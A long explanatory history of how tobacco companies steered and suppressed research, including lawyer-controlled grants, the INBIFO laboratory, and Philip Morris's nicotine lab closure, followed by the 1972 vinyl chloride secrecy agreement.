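The medical journal JAMA published the main academic study of this system, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995). The researchers examined how lawyers helped select projects and how the industry used the results to influence public policy. They read all the documents they could get from Brown & Williamson, its parent British American Tobacco (BAT) and other tobacco interests. An anonymous source supplied some of these, and the rest came from Congress and the private papers of a former BAT officer.

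They concluded that scientific merit had played little role in choosing the outside projects, contrary to what the industry told the public. The industry used the results for good publicity, to draw attention away from the health dangers of tobacco, and to influence policymakers, sometimes secretly.

In a 1978 memo to Brown & Williamson's chairman, Pepples wrote that the special projects aimed to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or in a legislative forum".

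The leaked papers were not a representative sample. Brown & Williamson said that a former paralegal at one of its law firms had stolen them, and a law firm's files contain more about lawyers' work than about laboratory research. The papers are strong evidence of how the special projects worked but weaker evidence about the advisory board's ordinary grants.

Kessler came to a similar view of the lawyers from a much larger record, which included witnesses from both sides and nearly 14,000 exhibits. She wrote that the lawyers had played an "absolutely central role" in the fraud (CNNMoney, 2006). On appeal, the companies' counsel said that they did not agree with her findings of fact but had not challenged any of them, according to the government's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* (Department of Justice).

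### The case for the ordinary grants

CTR gave most of its money to scientists whom few people would call industry witnesses. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, an article written while CTR was still giving grants, lists projects at Johns Hopkins, the University of California at Berkeley, New England Deaconess Hospital and the Sidney Farber Cancer Institute. In the article, the pathologist Sheldon Sommers claimed that no university or research institute still turned the money down. Sommers was not a neutral observer, having chaired CTR's advisory board for more than a decade before becoming its scientific director, but the listed projects show that eminent institutions were taking part.

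The companies relied on this record at the racketeering trial. McAllister testified about the Surgeon General's citations of CTR-funded work, the publications in which grantees reported links between smoking and disease, and the board members who came from the federal government's National Cancer Institute.

One of Pepples's own memos is good evidence that the lawyers did not control everything. In March 1977 he learned that CTR had been paying for an attempt to produce tumours in mice by injecting them with condensed tobacco smoke. He was "somewhat jarred", and Jacob had not known about the experiment either. Pepples called such work a "red light" test and warned that it would be a serious burden to the industry if it came out in litigation or at a legislative hearing.

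Critics of the Council for Tobacco Research object mainly to its choice of questions. Research on how cells make proteins may be excellent, and the Surgeon General may cite it, but it need not help anyone find out how many people cigarettes kill. The companies have no need to interfere with the results of research if its questions pose little threat to them. In 1974 the research director of the cigarette maker Lorillard acknowledged that the industry had historically selected its joint research programmes for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation".

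Good science could make the arrangement more useful to the companies. When smokers' families sued, the companies' lawyers cited the industry's support for CTR as proof that it was honestly searching for the truth, and grants to Johns Hopkins made that argument more persuasive. Pepples valued having CTR work in a "non-directed and independent fashion" because the company would not own the results.

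The critics' argument needs some limit, since every funder chooses topics, and a cancer charity that pays for basic biology is not hiding anything. CTR differs because its founders promised smokers in 1954 that they would investigate all phases of tobacco use and health, and they used the grants as evidence that they were doing so.

### Scientific reports routed through lawyers

A company could distance itself from CTR's research more easily than from work it did in-house or received from its parent. Lawyers therefore looked for ways to keep reports of such in-house and parent-company work from opponents in lawsuits. Legal privilege does not normally cover a laboratory report, but if the report goes to a lawyer first, with a covering letter that connects it to a lawsuit, the company can at least argue that it is litigation material.

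*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995), a companion to the JAMA study, examined how Brown & Williamson's attorneys responded to the threat of lawsuits. BAT's laboratories abroad sent the American company research that could have helped a smoker in court. In 1979 Kendrick Wells, one of Brown & Williamson's lawyers, advised that the law department should control these reports to have the best argument for privilege. Research staff could still ask to see the reports, so they would go on using them in their scientific work while the lawyers described them as preparation for a defence.

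Similar reasoning helped determine which account paid for a special project. At the 1981 meeting, Jacob said of one researcher's work that "we were afraid of discovery" by the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the industry. He said the lawyers had wanted to protect another researcher's work and "did not want it out in the open". According to the notes of the meeting, the lawyers had also moved some research on smokers' motivation to Special Account No. 4 because the commission might subpoena CTR.

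These notes became public through *Plaintiff v. Liggett Group*, a lawsuit over a smoker's death. The companies argued that the special projects were separate from CTR's independent research and therefore privileged. The trial judge, Sarokin, disagreed and found evidence that the industry had diverted potentially damaging research into the special projects to hide it. An appeals court set his order aside in 1992 and sent the case to another judge, so his ruling did not settle the matter, but the notes he quoted remain evidence.

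Kessler's judgment is firmer, because it followed a full trial. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (Blackstone Today, 2009) quotes her finding that the companies had improperly claimed privilege over many thousands of documents. *Seven Days to Go* (Discover) quotes a passage in which she wrote of lawyers sheltering behind "baseless assertions" of privilege. Companies facing hundreds of lawsuits need confidential scientific advice, and the law protects it. The tobacco companies abused that protection by claiming it for research they would have wanted even without the lawsuits.

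### INBIFO, the laboratory in Cologne

Philip Morris wanted to study how its cigarettes affected animals, but its managers did not want to do the research in the United States. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president, argued that the company needed its own biological data so that outsiders' results would not take it by surprise. The next year he proposed an in-house laboratory to study smoke inhalation in animals and test whether the smoke caused cancer. The chairman, Joseph Cullman, had "serious reservations" and was more comfortable with contract research in Europe, which he thought carried little risk of "unattractive repercussions in this country".

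In 1970 a research institute in Cologne called INBIFO came up for sale. Wakeham recommended it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country", and Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary.

Philip Morris tried to hide its connection with INBIFO. It appointed a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, as a go-between and recorded him as a consultant to its Swiss subsidiary. Only Philip Morris could authorise a study, but the reports reached its American staff through Rylander. Samples went to the Swiss staff, who forwarded them to Cologne. When a researcher suggested in 1977 sending them directly, a senior executive objected that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO". He suggested using a dummy address in Cologne if the detour was a problem.

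INBIFO's most sensitive work concerned sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that other people in the room breathe. In one experiment, which the laboratory reported in 1982, rats breathed either sidestream smoke or mainstream smoke, which the smoker draws in. All were exhausted at the end of the day. By the next morning the mainstream group had recovered, but the sidestream group still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds as they breathed. In another report, the laboratory concluded that it took two to four times as much mainstream smoke as sidestream smoke, measured by particles, to produce the same effects on weight, appetite, temperature and breathing.

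Philip Morris's files contain more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989. The laboratory's scientists do not appear to have published a paper on it until 1994, while the industry went on denying that other people's smoke was harmful. Outside scientists would probably have wanted the INBIFO results, because Wakeham had written that most investigators accepted mouse tests for cancer as the most reliable indicator available. Wakeham himself had questioned the relevance of those tests, and findings in rats do not show how much secondhand smoke harms people.

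Philip Morris clearly controlled the research at INBIFO, in Cologne, but keeping it outside the United States did not fully protect the company legally. In 1990 Philip Morris asked the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon whether the documents there could be obtained in discovery, and the firm advised that they could.

Rylander sued two anti-smoking campaigners who had accused him of scientific fraud over his undisclosed work for the industry. In 2003 an appeal court in Geneva cleared them of defamation, holding that they had shown the accusation to be true. In the American case, Kessler found more generally that the cigarette companies had "suppressed research".

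### The alleged gentleman's agreement

Some evidence suggests that the cigarette makers, who shared an interest in not testing, made a pact to limit it. William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified in 2002 that colleagues and superiors had told him of an agreement. As he understood it, no company would do in-house biological research on the cigarettes it sold. His testimony appears in SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement*.

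Farone was repeating what others had told him, but documents from the time also mention an agreement. Wakeham referred to one in his 1968 paper and said he had reason to believe other companies were increasing their own biological research in spite of it. In 1981 a report at R.J. Reynolds accused Philip Morris of breaking the agreement by running its own animal facilities, though the report called the agreement "alleged".

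The mutual accusations of cheating suggest that people in both companies believed there was an agreement, but also that it didn't bind anyone very tightly. Philip Morris's laboratories did biological work on both sides of the Atlantic, including nicotine experiments on rats in Virginia. This could mean that there was never an agreement, that the company broke it, or that its terms were narrower than Farone had heard. The evidence from INBIFO is just as ambiguous, since using a laboratory in Germany under a Swiss subsidiary might have let Philip Morris claim that it was keeping to the agreement.

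The Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* lists the gentleman's agreement among the companies' joint activities. Kessler's chapter on their joint organisations has no section on it, so it is safest to treat the pact as an allegation with some support in the documents. She did find that the companies made a related agreement at the 1953 meeting, promising that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others'. A company that kept this promise had less to gain from testing its own cigarettes, because it could not advertise a good result.

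## Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory and its closure in 1984

While INBIFO was exposing rats to smoke in Cologne, Philip Morris also ran a small rat laboratory at its research centre in Richmond, Virginia, to study nicotine. The psychologist Victor DeNoble directed it from 1980 until the company closed it in 1984. The fullest account is his sworn statement for the racketeering trial, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, in which the government's lawyers questioned him about the company's own reports and letters. These documents confirm much of what he says, but some of the most striking events he describes are supported only by his memory.

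### The search for a safer nicotine

In the winter of 1979 William Dunn, who managed Philip Morris's research on smokers' behaviour, telephoned DeNoble at the University of Minnesota. According to Salon's *Civil warrior* (2000), Dunn knew about experiments that DeNoble had not yet finished or published. Minnesota was then the leading university for research on drug dependence, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a federal agency, later adopted the university's techniques as the standard way to classify addictive substances.

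Dunn wanted help with a nicotine analogue, a molecule that differs slightly from nicotine. Nicotine speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. Philip Morris was looking for an analogue that had neither effect but gave the brain the same reward. It could then replace the nicotine in tobacco with the analogue and sell a less harmful cigarette. DeNoble says he accepted because a tobacco company was asking him to make its product safer.

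The project made sense only if people smoked mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain. DeNoble read the programme's reports going back to about 1970 and found that all of its work was based on this assumption. He never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it, and he does not think he ever saw a document on nicotine research that mentioned taste.

The company's chemists made the analogues, and DeNoble's group tested several hundred of them. Leo Abood, a biochemist at the University of Rochester who advised the company, used guinea pig intestine to check the promising ones for effects on the heart. He had also discovered that rats react in a characteristic way when nicotine or a similar drug is put directly into the brain, so the laboratory could quickly recognise nicotine-like compounds. One analogue, 2'-methylnicotine, had nicotine's effect on the brain without its effect on the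 heart.

DeNoble remembers that rats took 2'-methylnicotine as readily as nicotine. His progress report from August 1981 shows that the experiment was under way, but he has not found its result in any of the old reports he has seen since.

### Rats, levers and blocking drugs

To judge a substitute for nicotine, the laboratory needed a good measure of nicotine's own effects. Its main measure was self-administration. Researchers surgically connect a rat's vein to a pump and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever does nothing, and the other delivers a dose of nicotine. If the rat presses the nicotine lever more and more often and keeps doing so, nicotine is a "reinforcer", something an animal will work to get.

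Researchers outside the company had already tested whether rats would press a lever for nicotine, but they had used food to encourage the animals. That made it hard to tell whether a rat wanted the nicotine or associated the lever with a meal. DeNoble's group used no food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of the usual 11 to 13.

They used about 18 rats, a fairly large number for this kind of work because researchers compare each rat with itself under different conditions. The rats pressed for nicotine until it was no longer available, and they pressed more often when the researchers reduced the dose. Jack Henningfield, an addiction researcher who had trained at Minnesota with DeNoble and later worked for NIDA, had seen the same increase with alcohol. He explains in *Written Direct Examination of Jack E. Henningfield, Ph.D* that animals seldom press enough to make up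 fully for a smaller dose.

The group then used two drugs to find out where nicotine had this effect. Mecamylamine blocks nicotine in the brain, and rats given it did not dose themselves with nicotine. Hexamethonium blocks nicotine only outside the brain, and rats given it kept dosing themselves. The reward therefore came from nicotine's action in the brain, not from an effect elsewhere in the body such as a faster heartbeat.

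DeNoble reported that nicotine was a "weak reinforcer", meaning that rats will not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. Researchers can measure this by raising the number of lever presses required for a dose from ten to a hundred or a thousand. But a drug's strength as a reinforcer in rats is an imperfect guide to its strength in people, and DeNoble points out that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats.

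Self-administration does not prove addiction either, since a hungry rat will also press a lever for food. DeNoble regards it as one hallmark of a drug that people may abuse, but not as sufficient evidence, and he explained this in memos to senior managers. He had designed the test to compare compounds, not to determine whether nicotine was addictive.

Two other experiments addressed that question more directly. His colleague Paul Mele injected rats with nicotine over several days while they worked a lever for food. The drug impaired their performance at first, but the impairment shrank with repetition, and Mele needed higher doses to produce the original effect. Doctors often cite such tolerance as a sign of addiction. When the group stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it regularly, it saw no change in their behaviour. This result helped the company because scientists at the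 time considered withdrawal symptoms a classic feature of drug dependence.

### The work on acetaldehyde

In late 1981 the laboratory turned to other chemicals in smoke and picked out acetaldehyde, which the body also produces when it breaks down alcohol. Cigarette smoke contains almost as much acetaldehyde as nicotine. Some scientists had suspected that acetaldehyde helped cause alcoholism, but nobody had confirmed this.

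The 1982 laboratory report describes giving rats doses of nicotine and acetaldehyde that were too low for either to act as a reinforcer alone. The rats pressed a lever to get the two together, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Executives in New York then asked, through research director Tom Osdene, which ratio of the two was most reinforcing. The preliminary answer was about one to one.

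In June 1982 another Philip Morris researcher, Frank Ryan, compared the levels of nicotine and acetaldehyde in existing brands with the brands' sales. DeNoble remembers that the two chemicals predicted the best sellers with more than 80 percent accuracy, but meeting notes give 96 percent. This correlation does not show that the chemicals caused the sales, and DeNoble says he and his colleagues thought it lent only "anecdotal credibility" to their experiments.

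DeNoble was not yet at odds with his employer in January 1982. The day after a meeting on the project that month, he sketched a cigarette filter that would let the company adjust nicotine analogues, acetaldehyde and flavourings. He recalls that executives at a meeting that month discussed using the best ratio in a product for South America. He does not know whether Philip Morris used his findings in any cigarette it sold.

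### How Philip Morris controlled the results

DeNoble says that for about the first two years his bosses forbade him to discuss the animal work with colleagues outside the project, and that the rats arrived at night or very early in the morning. Acetaldehyde was code-named E-44. In a March 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, his manager, Jim Charles, wrote that "because of the sensitive nature of Vic's assignment" much of the documentation of his work went only to directors and vice-presidents.

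Charles, Osdene and Dunn also asked him to review public health reports that called smoking addictive. He was to write as an academic outsider would, without using what he knew from Richmond, which included the best unpublished evidence on the question. They explained that they wanted a reply ready for public use that contained nothing from the research centre.

The company did not keep everything secret. According to DeNoble's testimony, it treated six of the laboratory's findings as follows while he worked there:

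| Finding | What Philip Morris decided |
|---|---|
| Nicotine in a rat's brain produces a characteristic reaction | Let him publish in 1981 |
| A brain area involved in balance is mainly responsible for that reaction | Refused permission |
| Rats give themselves nicotine for its effect on the brain | Approved the paper in January 1983, then ordered him to withdraw it in July |
| Rats become tolerant to nicotine | Refused permission |
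| Nicotine and acetaldehyde strengthen each other | Treated the work as highly confidential |
| Rats behave normally when nicotine stops | Encouraged him to publish |

DeNoble says that the last of these was the only study the company encouraged him to publish. In the March 1983 memo, Charles called the result "most important for PM and the industry", which supports DeNoble's account of the company's interest in it. The finding was honest, and DeNoble did not dispute it. But someone who read only the papers that Philip Morris favoured would have learned that rats could stop taking nicotine without trouble, and not that they would work to get it.

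The self-administration paper got furthest. DeNoble submitted it for internal review in the autumn of 1982. Late that year he and his managers presented the laboratory's work at headquarters in New York. DeNoble recalls that Ross Millhiser, a senior executive at the meeting, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In early 1983 lawyers arrived in Richmond and spent about six months reading and copying the laboratory's documents. Charles and Osdene told DeNoble that the industry faced lawsuits.

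Philip Morris had cleared DeNoble's paper in January, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and scheduled it for September. In July, Charles and Osdene told DeNoble to withdraw it and to cancel his planned poster presentation to the American Psychological Association. DeNoble does not remember the exact reason, but thinks Charles said that the New York office considered the timing wrong and would try to publish later. The journal's editor, Herbert Barry, confirmed to the Deseret News in 1994 that the company had forced the withdrawal, which he called highly unusual for an accepted paper.

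Documents record the lawyers' objections. On 27 July 1983, Patrick Sirridge of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the firm that helped choose the industry's special projects, warned Philip Morris in a letter that tolerance was a recognised hallmark of addiction and that "performing and publishing" nicotine research seemed "ill advised from a litigation point of view". MUSC's *1980*, an online exhibit on the industry's history, quotes the letter. In a draft report that appears in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, the company's outside lawyers wrote that one of DeNoble's studies would "strengthen the adverse case of cigarette smoking as an addiction".

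### The closure on 5 April 1984

The dates do not support the online exhibit's claim that the company closed the laboratory within days of its lawyers' advice. Philip Morris promoted DeNoble on 1 August 1983, five days after Sirridge's letter, and SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble* lists papers from the laboratory as late as February 1984.

According to DeNoble, his managers spent September 1983 looking for somewhere else to do the acetaldehyde work. They considered a company laboratory in Switzerland and a university. They also suggested firing him and his colleagues, who would then set up an independent laboratory and sell their services back to Philip Morris. The company had bought INBIFO for much the same reason, but this time it did not act on any of the ideas.

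In November 1983 Shep Pollack, who DeNoble believes was then president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats press for nicotine and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. Before DeNoble could answer, a company lawyer named Fred Newman told DeNoble not to. Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same test, and DeNoble said it was exactly the one NIDA would use. This account rests on DeNoble's statement alone, though he says Mele was there.

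DeNoble says that in January 1984 the company told him to expand his work. On 5 April, Charles called him in, praised the group's work, and said that Philip Morris was ending animal research at once. Charles told him to switch off the equipment and kill the rats, including those in unfinished experiments. DeNoble remembers being told that this was because the work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation".

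No company document in his testimony states that reason, but it is close to what Sirridge had advised. The eight months in between are harder to explain. Perhaps the scientists who managed the laboratory wanted it to continue and the lawyers eventually won. That would also explain the promotion and the attempts to move the work elsewhere.

When DeNoble returned the following week to open a safe, he found the cages, equipment and data gone. The formal annual reports survived, because scientists had to send copies to the company's central files, and the government used them in the racketeering trial. But the closure hid the research and also ended it, including the still preliminary work on the best ratio of nicotine to acetaldehyde.

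### The letters of 1986

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no expiry date when he joined. In March 1985 he asked Osdene for permission to submit his research for publication, and Osdene refused in a note that May. DeNoble decided to go ahead anyway. He accepted that a company might hold back research to protect a product or a patent, but he thought Philip Morris was withholding his "simply because the company didn't like what it said".

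In early 1986 he and Mele sent the self-administration paper and the one on the brain site to *Psychopharmacology*. They also presented the tolerance results at a conference in St Louis. On 23 April Eric Taussig, a lawyer for Philip Morris's parent company, wrote that the talk had breached the agreement. When they spoke at another conference that August, Ryan was there. Taussig wrote again on 10 September, this time by certified mail, and warned that any further breach would "result in action being taken".

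DeNoble telephoned Taussig, who he says was furious, and then the journal's editor. The brain-site paper had already gone to press, but the self-administration paper had not reached proofs, and DeNoble withdrew it a second time because Philip Morris had threatened to sue. Both of Taussig's letters were exhibits at the trial, which makes this the best documented part of the story.

### Disclosure and denial in 1994

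FDA investigators contacted DeNoble around February 1994, and he told them about the secrecy agreement. On 25 March the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Kessler suggested in his *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* (1994) that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. At the hearing he also disclosed that the 1983 study existed, and Waxman released copies six days later.

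Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says*, the company said it had never sought an injunction against any of DeNoble's research and had found five publications based on his nicotine work there. It said he had once skipped its review process and it had told him not to publish until he completed it. That may describe 1986, when he did submit without permission, but not 1983, when by his account the paper had passed the review.

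On 14 April the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris USA, gave the company's fullest reply on DeNoble, which appears in the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. He called the charge of suppression false. He said that DeNoble had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, that other scientists had already shown nicotine to be a reinforcer, and that the manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive and even stated that stopping it "does not result in physiological dependency".

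Campbell was right that some newspapers had overstated the manuscript's findings. They reported that DeNoble's group had found nicotine addictive, which the group itself had not claimed. He was also right that the basic finding was not new, since DeNoble acknowledges at least three earlier publications on nicotine self-administration in rats. Campbell added that a few specialists knew of the manuscript because Henningfield, to whom DeNoble had sent a draft for comment, had cited it in a 1984 review. But none of this answers the charge that the company had stopped a journal from publishing an accepted paper.

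At the same hearing, Andrew Tisch, the head of Lorillard, responded to the subcommittee's request for studies of nicotine's effects on the body and mind. According to Frontline, he said, "Lorillard has not undertaken any such research."

DeNoble testified to Waxman's subcommittee on 28 April. According to SourceWatch, Philip Morris staff drafted an article for small newspapers the next month, complaining that the press had ignored his dismissal from the drug company DuPont Merck for allegedly falsifying research. DeNoble says that DuPont Merck blamed him for a statistical error in work he had never done, and that it withdrew that explanation after he sued. The dispute bears on his credibility, but not on the parts of his account that are based on Philip Morris's own letters.

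### What later research found

Researchers in Toronto confirmed the main result. *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule* (Corrigall and Coen, 1989) reported that rats pressed a lever for nicotine, and that mecamylamine reduced the pressing but hexamethonium did not, as DeNoble and Mele had found with the same two drugs. Henningfield told the Deseret News that the withdrawal of DeNoble and Mele's paper had set the field back at least six years, until the Canadian work. He probably meant the method, because researchers already knew that nicotine could be a reinforcer but lacked a clean way to study it in rats.

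Nicotine still has a reputation as a weak reinforcer in rats, and *GPR55 is expressed in glutamate neurons and functionally modulates drug taking*, a recent study of rats and mice, describes it as weak compared with cocaine. But in *High Reinforcing Efficacy of Nicotine in Non-Human Primates*, Le Foll, Wertheim and Goldberg (2007) gave five squirrel monkeys access to nicotine for up to two years and found that it was a powerful reinforcer. They did the study because scientists still disagreed about whether animals would reliably take nicotine.

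In 2005 Belluzzi, Wang and Leslie reported that acetaldehyde made adolescent rats start taking nicotine more readily, which fits the Richmond work on the two chemicals.

The finding Philip Morris liked best, that nicotine did not cause withdrawal, has held up least well. Researchers can now measure withdrawal by letting a rat stimulate a reward area of its own brain with weak electric pulses. If the rat needs a stronger current than before, it is probably getting less pleasure from the same stimulation. Muelken, Schmidt and colleagues used this method to detect withdrawal after only two days of nicotine in *A Two-Day Continuous Nicotine Infusion Is Sufficient to Demonstrate Nicotine Withdrawal* (2015).

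Whether rats show withdrawal also depends on their exposure to nicotine. In *Blockade of nicotine self-administration with nicotinic antagonists in rats*, animals that took nicotine for an hour a day showed no bodily signs of withdrawal a day later. But Charles had described the doses in DeNoble's study as chronic and high, so DeNoble's rats may well have had withdrawal that a lever-pressing test was too crude to detect.

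In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit publicly that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018), although MUSC quotes a similar statement about smoking from the company's website in 1999. *Psychopharmacology* published the self-administration paper in 2006, twenty years after accepting it for the second time.

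## The vinyl chloride secrecy agreement

European makers of vinyl chloride had helped pay for a study in which animals that breathed the gas developed cancer. In 1972 they showed the results to their American competitors on condition that the Americans keep them secret. Unlike Philip Morris, which could stop DeNoble's paper because it owned his results, the American companies did not own the results of this study.

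### The gas and the workplace limit

Vinyl chloride is the raw material of PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and blood bags. Until the mid-1970s, some companies also used it as the propellant in hairspray, so hairdressers breathed it in. *Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, puts world output at about 7 million tonnes in 1971.

In the United States, about 1,500 people worked in plants that made vinyl chloride gas and about 5,000 in plants that turned it into PVC (Falk, Creech and colleagues, 1974, *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant*). The men who cleaned the reactors probably breathed in the most gas. Until the late 1960s, Goodrich lowered men into the empty reactors at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to chip plastic off the walls, which released gas trapped in the plastic.

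From 1954 the recommended limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million (ppm). The Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), the industry's trade body, had in effect set this limit, and a consultant to Union Carbide noted in 1959 that it was based on a single guinea pig study from the 1930s. That year V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, wrote privately to Goodrich that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow published its animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended 50 ppm. The voluntary body of hygienists that issued the limits also proposed 50 ppm but postponed the change after companies objected in 1966. The recommended limit was lowered to 200 ppm in 1971, but the legal limit stayed at 500 ppm because OSHA, the new federal safety agency, had adopted an older list.

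The companies had already kept one disease quiet. In 1964 John Creech, a physician who examined workers for Goodrich, found four men with acroosteolysis, a painful condition that destroys bone in the fingers. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for more cases "as quietly as possible". The MCA later paid the University of Michigan to study the disease. In 1969 the researchers recommended enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm and warned that 500 ppm might not be safe. An MCA committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. The version published in 1971 called the cause unknown and left out the warning about 500 ppm.

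### Tumours at 30,000 and at 250 parts per million

The Belgian company Solvay, which had seen the same bone disease in its own factories, asked the Italian doctor Luigi Viola to reproduce it in animals. From 1967 Viola exposed rats to 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for four hours a day, five days a week, for a year. He did not reproduce the bone disease, but after ten months 70 percent of the rats had malignant tumours of the skin and lungs. He reported this at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970.

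Viola's dose was 60 times the legal limit, so a manufacturer could still argue that his results had little to do with factory work. Cesare Maltoni, who directed a cancer institute in Bologna, set out to test lower doses. His project began in July 1971 in a laboratory in a medieval castle and eventually used more than 7,000 rats, mice and hamsters. The Italian company Montedison backed it first, and ICI, Solvay and the French firm Rhône-Progil joined. According to Soffritti and colleagues, however, public institutions paid most of the project's cost, which exceeded $2 million over ten years.

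By late 1972 Maltoni had found liver and kidney cancers in animals that breathed 250 ppm of vinyl chloride, half the concentration American law allowed workers to breathe all day.

### How the agreement worked

In 1972 Dow and other American manufacturers signed an agreement with the European companies to keep Maltoni's results confidential, and ICI collected the signatures. On 14 November European and American companies met at the MCA's headquarters in Washington to discuss the findings. D. M. Elliott of ICI would not talk about the European work until everyone had cleared the notepaper off the tables.

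Albert Clark of the MCA gave the fullest defence of the arrangement in a letter to *Science* (July 1975). He wrote that the agreement resembled those that sponsors and research institutions commonly make, with new data belonging to the institution and final results released through scientific channels once the study was complete and had been evaluated. He said nobody had intended to withhold bad news. According to Clark, MCA rules required prompt public reporting of all data "developed under its auspices", and the association had always complied for vinyl chloride.

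Those terms gave every American firm reasons it could cite for not disclosing the data. The data belonged to an institute in Italy, and the study was unfinished, so there were no final results to release. The MCA's rule on publication did not apply, because the MCA had not commissioned the work. A firm that disclosed the data anyway would break its agreement with the competitors supplying it.

This defence has some merit. Without a promise of confidentiality the Europeans might not have shared the results, and scientists have good reason to dislike the release of unfinished work. But the promise was easier to lift than the defence suggests. By Clark's own account, when the MCA asked the Europeans on 17 April 1973 to join it in informing their governments, they "readily agreed". The Americans had by then known about the tumours for five months. The promise also did not stop companies from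 improving the ventilation in their own plants.

Clark's claim about the MCA's record is technically defensible, but the publications he cited included the Michigan study of the bone disease, and readers of that study had never seen the warning about 500 ppm.

The companies also took a legal risk by staying silent. In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards for the US government, formally requested all information on the dangers of vinyl chloride. Soffritti and colleagues describe compliance as mandatory, although Congress did not create a general duty to report such risks until 1976. A 1973 document in the MCA's files warned that a legal memo on concealing the link between vinyl chloride and cancer "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the companies told neither the public nor the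 government. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* (2005) quotes this document and another 1973 memo, in which a chemical company supervisor worried about "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population" from aerosols.

### What the companies told NIOSH on 17 July 1973

Four representatives of the American industry and David Duffield of ICI visited NIOSH in July. Soffritti and colleagues, relying on the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, write that the visitors mentioned Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm but not Maltoni's at 250 ppm. The MCA's own notes of the meeting contradict this. Best sent the notes, *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (1973), to the sponsoring companies three days later, marked confidential. They record that Donald Lassiter of NIOSH asked about the European study, and that Duffield gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared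 and said the untreated animals had none.

Best had attended the meeting for the MCA and may have wanted its members to think well of it. But he probably would not have invented an admission in a confidential circular to companies that already knew the figure.

Judging by the notes, though, the meeting was not frank. Duffield's prepared remarks mentioned only "some tumors" and no firm conclusions, and he gave the figure when Lassiter asked. He also criticised Viola's study and said that an exhaustive examination of ICI's workers had found no sign of harm. The visitors left the MCA's safety sheet, last revised in April 1972, which linked tumours in rats to "long-term high level exposures". That had been a fair summary of Viola's work, but by July 1973 the companies knew it was out of date.

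According to the notes, nobody mentioned the secrecy agreement or said where in the body Maltoni's tumours were. Four Goodrich workers had already died of a rare liver cancer by then, and Falk and colleagues found those cases the next year by searching the plant's death records. A doctor who knew the animals had liver tumours would have had a reason to look sooner.

Keith Jacobson of NIOSH also said he had been puzzled by a telephone call from someone who could not buy vinyl chloride as an aerosol propellant. The men from Dow and Ethyl Corporation replied that their companies no longer sold it for that use, but the notes do not include a reason.

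NIOSH did not treat the news as urgent either. Its director called the meeting "highly useful" and asked for progress reports. At least one other government scientist had known since April, when Maltoni showed a table of preliminary results at a symposium in Bologna. According to Clark, Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute attended, discussed the work afterwards and thought it should go to an international panel, and the panel also considered it preliminary.

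A committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science later wrote that the MCA appeared to have deliberately deceived NIOSH. Clark denied it. The biochemist John Edsall, who had summarised the committee's report, replied in the same issue of *Science* but did not repeat the charge of deception. He was troubled that "extremely ominous findings" in animals had raised no great alarm until people fell ill. The notes support that criticism better than the charge of deception.

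### The deaths in Louisville

On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH about several deaths from angiosarcoma of the liver at its Louisville plant, and the next day it announced that it was investigating three of them. Creech, who had found the bone disease ten years earlier, had also recognised these cases.

Doctors diagnosed about 25 cases of this cancer a year in the United States. At that rate, the roughly 270 people who made PVC at Louisville would have one case in about 30,000 years. Falk and colleagues counted seven cases there between 1964 and February 1974, including two found when the company screened its workforce. One of those two men had no symptoms. By August, NIOSH knew of 21 cases among PVC workers worldwide.

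Goodrich came forward 14 months after the Washington meeting. Soffritti and colleagues think Maltoni's results influenced its decision. If so, the companies' exchange of data did some good, because it helped Goodrich understand what its dead workers had in common.

### The new standard and what it cost

Maltoni presented his findings at an OSHA hearing on 15 February 1974, and in April OSHA cut the exposure limit to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. In May Maltoni reported tumours in rats exposed to 50 ppm. OSHA then set the limit at 1 ppm, which took effect in April 1975.

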